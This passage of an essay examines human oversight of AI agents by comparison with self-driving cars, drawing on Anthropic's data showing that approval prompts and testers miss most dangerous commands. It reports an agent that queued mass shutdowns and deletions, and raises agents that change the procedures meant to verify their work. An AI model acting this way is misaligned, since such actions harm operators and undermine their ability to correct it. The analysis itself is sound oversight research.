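Approval therefore solves the timing problem, but it can require more attention than anyone has. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review properly, every hour of its work needs 8.3 hours of review. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, a person who reviewed only the irreversible actions would spend 4 minutes an hour checking 8 of them. However, the estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, and a reviewer would never see a dangerous action that the system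 had wrongly classed as reversible.

If an action can be undone, the deadline for catching a mistake is the moment when undoing it stops working. A company that keeps backups for 30 days has up to 30 days to notice that an agent deleted the wrong file. Few driving errors can be undone like this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, which operators can often reset, from physical ones, where changes persist. An agent that moves chemicals around a laboratory is much like a car in this respect.

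A single command can also do a lot of damage. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A person who approved them by mistake might have had no chance to correct the error.

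### Controls that work and stops that are safe

Drivers can usually count on the brake pedal, but controls in more complex systems can behave unexpectedly. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let the sailors at the helm transfer control without realising it.

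An agent's stop button can mislead its user in a similar way. It may halt the agent but not a program the agent started earlier or a second agent it instructed. Tan adds that agents that can redesign a system could also change the procedure meant to verify their work.

An automated system that can stop must also be able to stop safely. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, gives examples in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi braked to a halt halfway through a left turn, and an oncoming car hit it. On another occasion, about 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their control centre and caused a large traffic jam.

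Pausing an agent is usually much safer than stopping a car in traffic, because a half-written program can sit untouched for a week. But an agent that stops while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) therefore replaces the car's minimal risk manoeuvre with a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier stable state. A rollback can restore the databases, but it can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

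### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its agents can safely work with less supervision. Its February 2026 study covers a period when Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

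Anthropic thinks experienced users moved from checking every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but like the MIT data on Tesla drivers, the figures leave out errors nobody noticed. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. A high interruption rate is therefore weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input.

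Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions resemble takeover requests, except that the work can wait for an answer. Cummings argued in 2023 that language models could not assess whether their own estimates were good enough. This pattern suggests that newer models can do so to some extent, although Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Like a car, the agent makes no request when it fails to detect an error.

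A later experiment tested directly whether people catch dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then tested its automated check on the same commands.

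| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost no protection as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the first check missed, which would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the first check's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

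The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the vigilance decrement, though the fall is much steeper than Mackworth found with his clock. However, testers who clicked through prompts without reading them may have reached 50 sooner, in which case part of the fall reflects which testers were being measured at that point.

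The 13.6 per cent figure is probably a poor estimate of how developers behave at work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer may recognise the name of the company's main database. But evidence from ordinary use also suggests that many people pay little attention to the prompts. Users approved 97 per cent of them, which would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe. However, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, much as some Tesla drivers nudged the wheel to silence a reminder.

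Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to approve single actions. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge as a whole, although many of the rejections probably had nothing to do with safety. People on Volvo's track also did better when responding to one clear request than when supervising continuously.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for most individual and team users, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.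 That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6 per cent detection rate unless people review a single important change more carefully than a routine prompt that comes after many others. The figures for plans are some evidence that they do.

### Who gets the blame

A supervisor who misses an error may also take the blame for it. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed despite having had little control. The nearest operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology and the organisation behind it rather than the person at the controls.

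One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But no instrument in the control room directly showed how much cooling water there was, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. In discussing Air France 447, Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A carmaker could make the same argument about a time budget that is too short for many drivers.

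Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer, partly because the technicians could not have known about the overdoses. People who supervise agents are more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because the approval log records that the user saw the command and accepted it, but not that it was, for example, the sixtieth prompt that hour.

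Crootof and colleagues trace the problem to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers compare these strengths, then add a person to supply whatever the machine lacks. This ignores how the person and the machine affect each other. The person may slow the system down and still have too little time to make an informed decision. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a design flaw in the plane's automated flight controls, which the pilots' training materials had not adequately described.

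Ben Green found the same tendency in government. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that such rules make flawed systems seem safe and shift responsibility to junior staff. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to publish evidence that human oversight works and to win public approval.

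The idea of a "moral crumple zone" does not excuse every operator. Elish wrote about the Tempe crash before the NTSB had published its full findings, and Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. It fits better where even a careful person would have failed, as with the half-second payment.

### The case for a person who can step in

Live intervention can still help. Anthropic's automated check missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and Cummings warns that AI systems fail in ways their designers find hard to predict. A person may recognise a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. Many problems also develop slowly enough for a person to act. By January 2026, one in a thousand of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes. In a turn that long, a user who checks every 10 minutes could stop an agent that had misunderstood the task long before it finished.

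Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements will not apply before December 2027, and many coding agents fall outside the high-risk category.

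Article 14 directly addresses four of the five conditions: noticing, understanding, a working control and a safe state. It sets no response time, although it requires oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate these systems. The research Green reviewed suggests that making people aware of over-reliance will help only a little, since they continue to defer to automation even after training and explicit instructions to check it. The article's strength is that it places duties on the company that designs the system as well as relying on the person who watches it.

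According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. This is a sensible minimum, but it does not ensure that the person will step in when needed. Uber's test car had a working brake pedal throughout the drive, but Vasquez did not notice in time that she needed to use it.

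A company can test whether its stop control works by pressing it and timing how long every process takes to halt. It is harder to test whether anyone would press it in time, though this is much easier for software than for cars. A test car might have to drive 3 million km to produce the 300 or so dangerous errors needed to show that people miss no more than 1 per cent. Anthropic presented more than three times as many dangerous commands in a single study, without running any of them. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system that plants false failures, so a company might do better to run such tests in separate exercises than during daily work.
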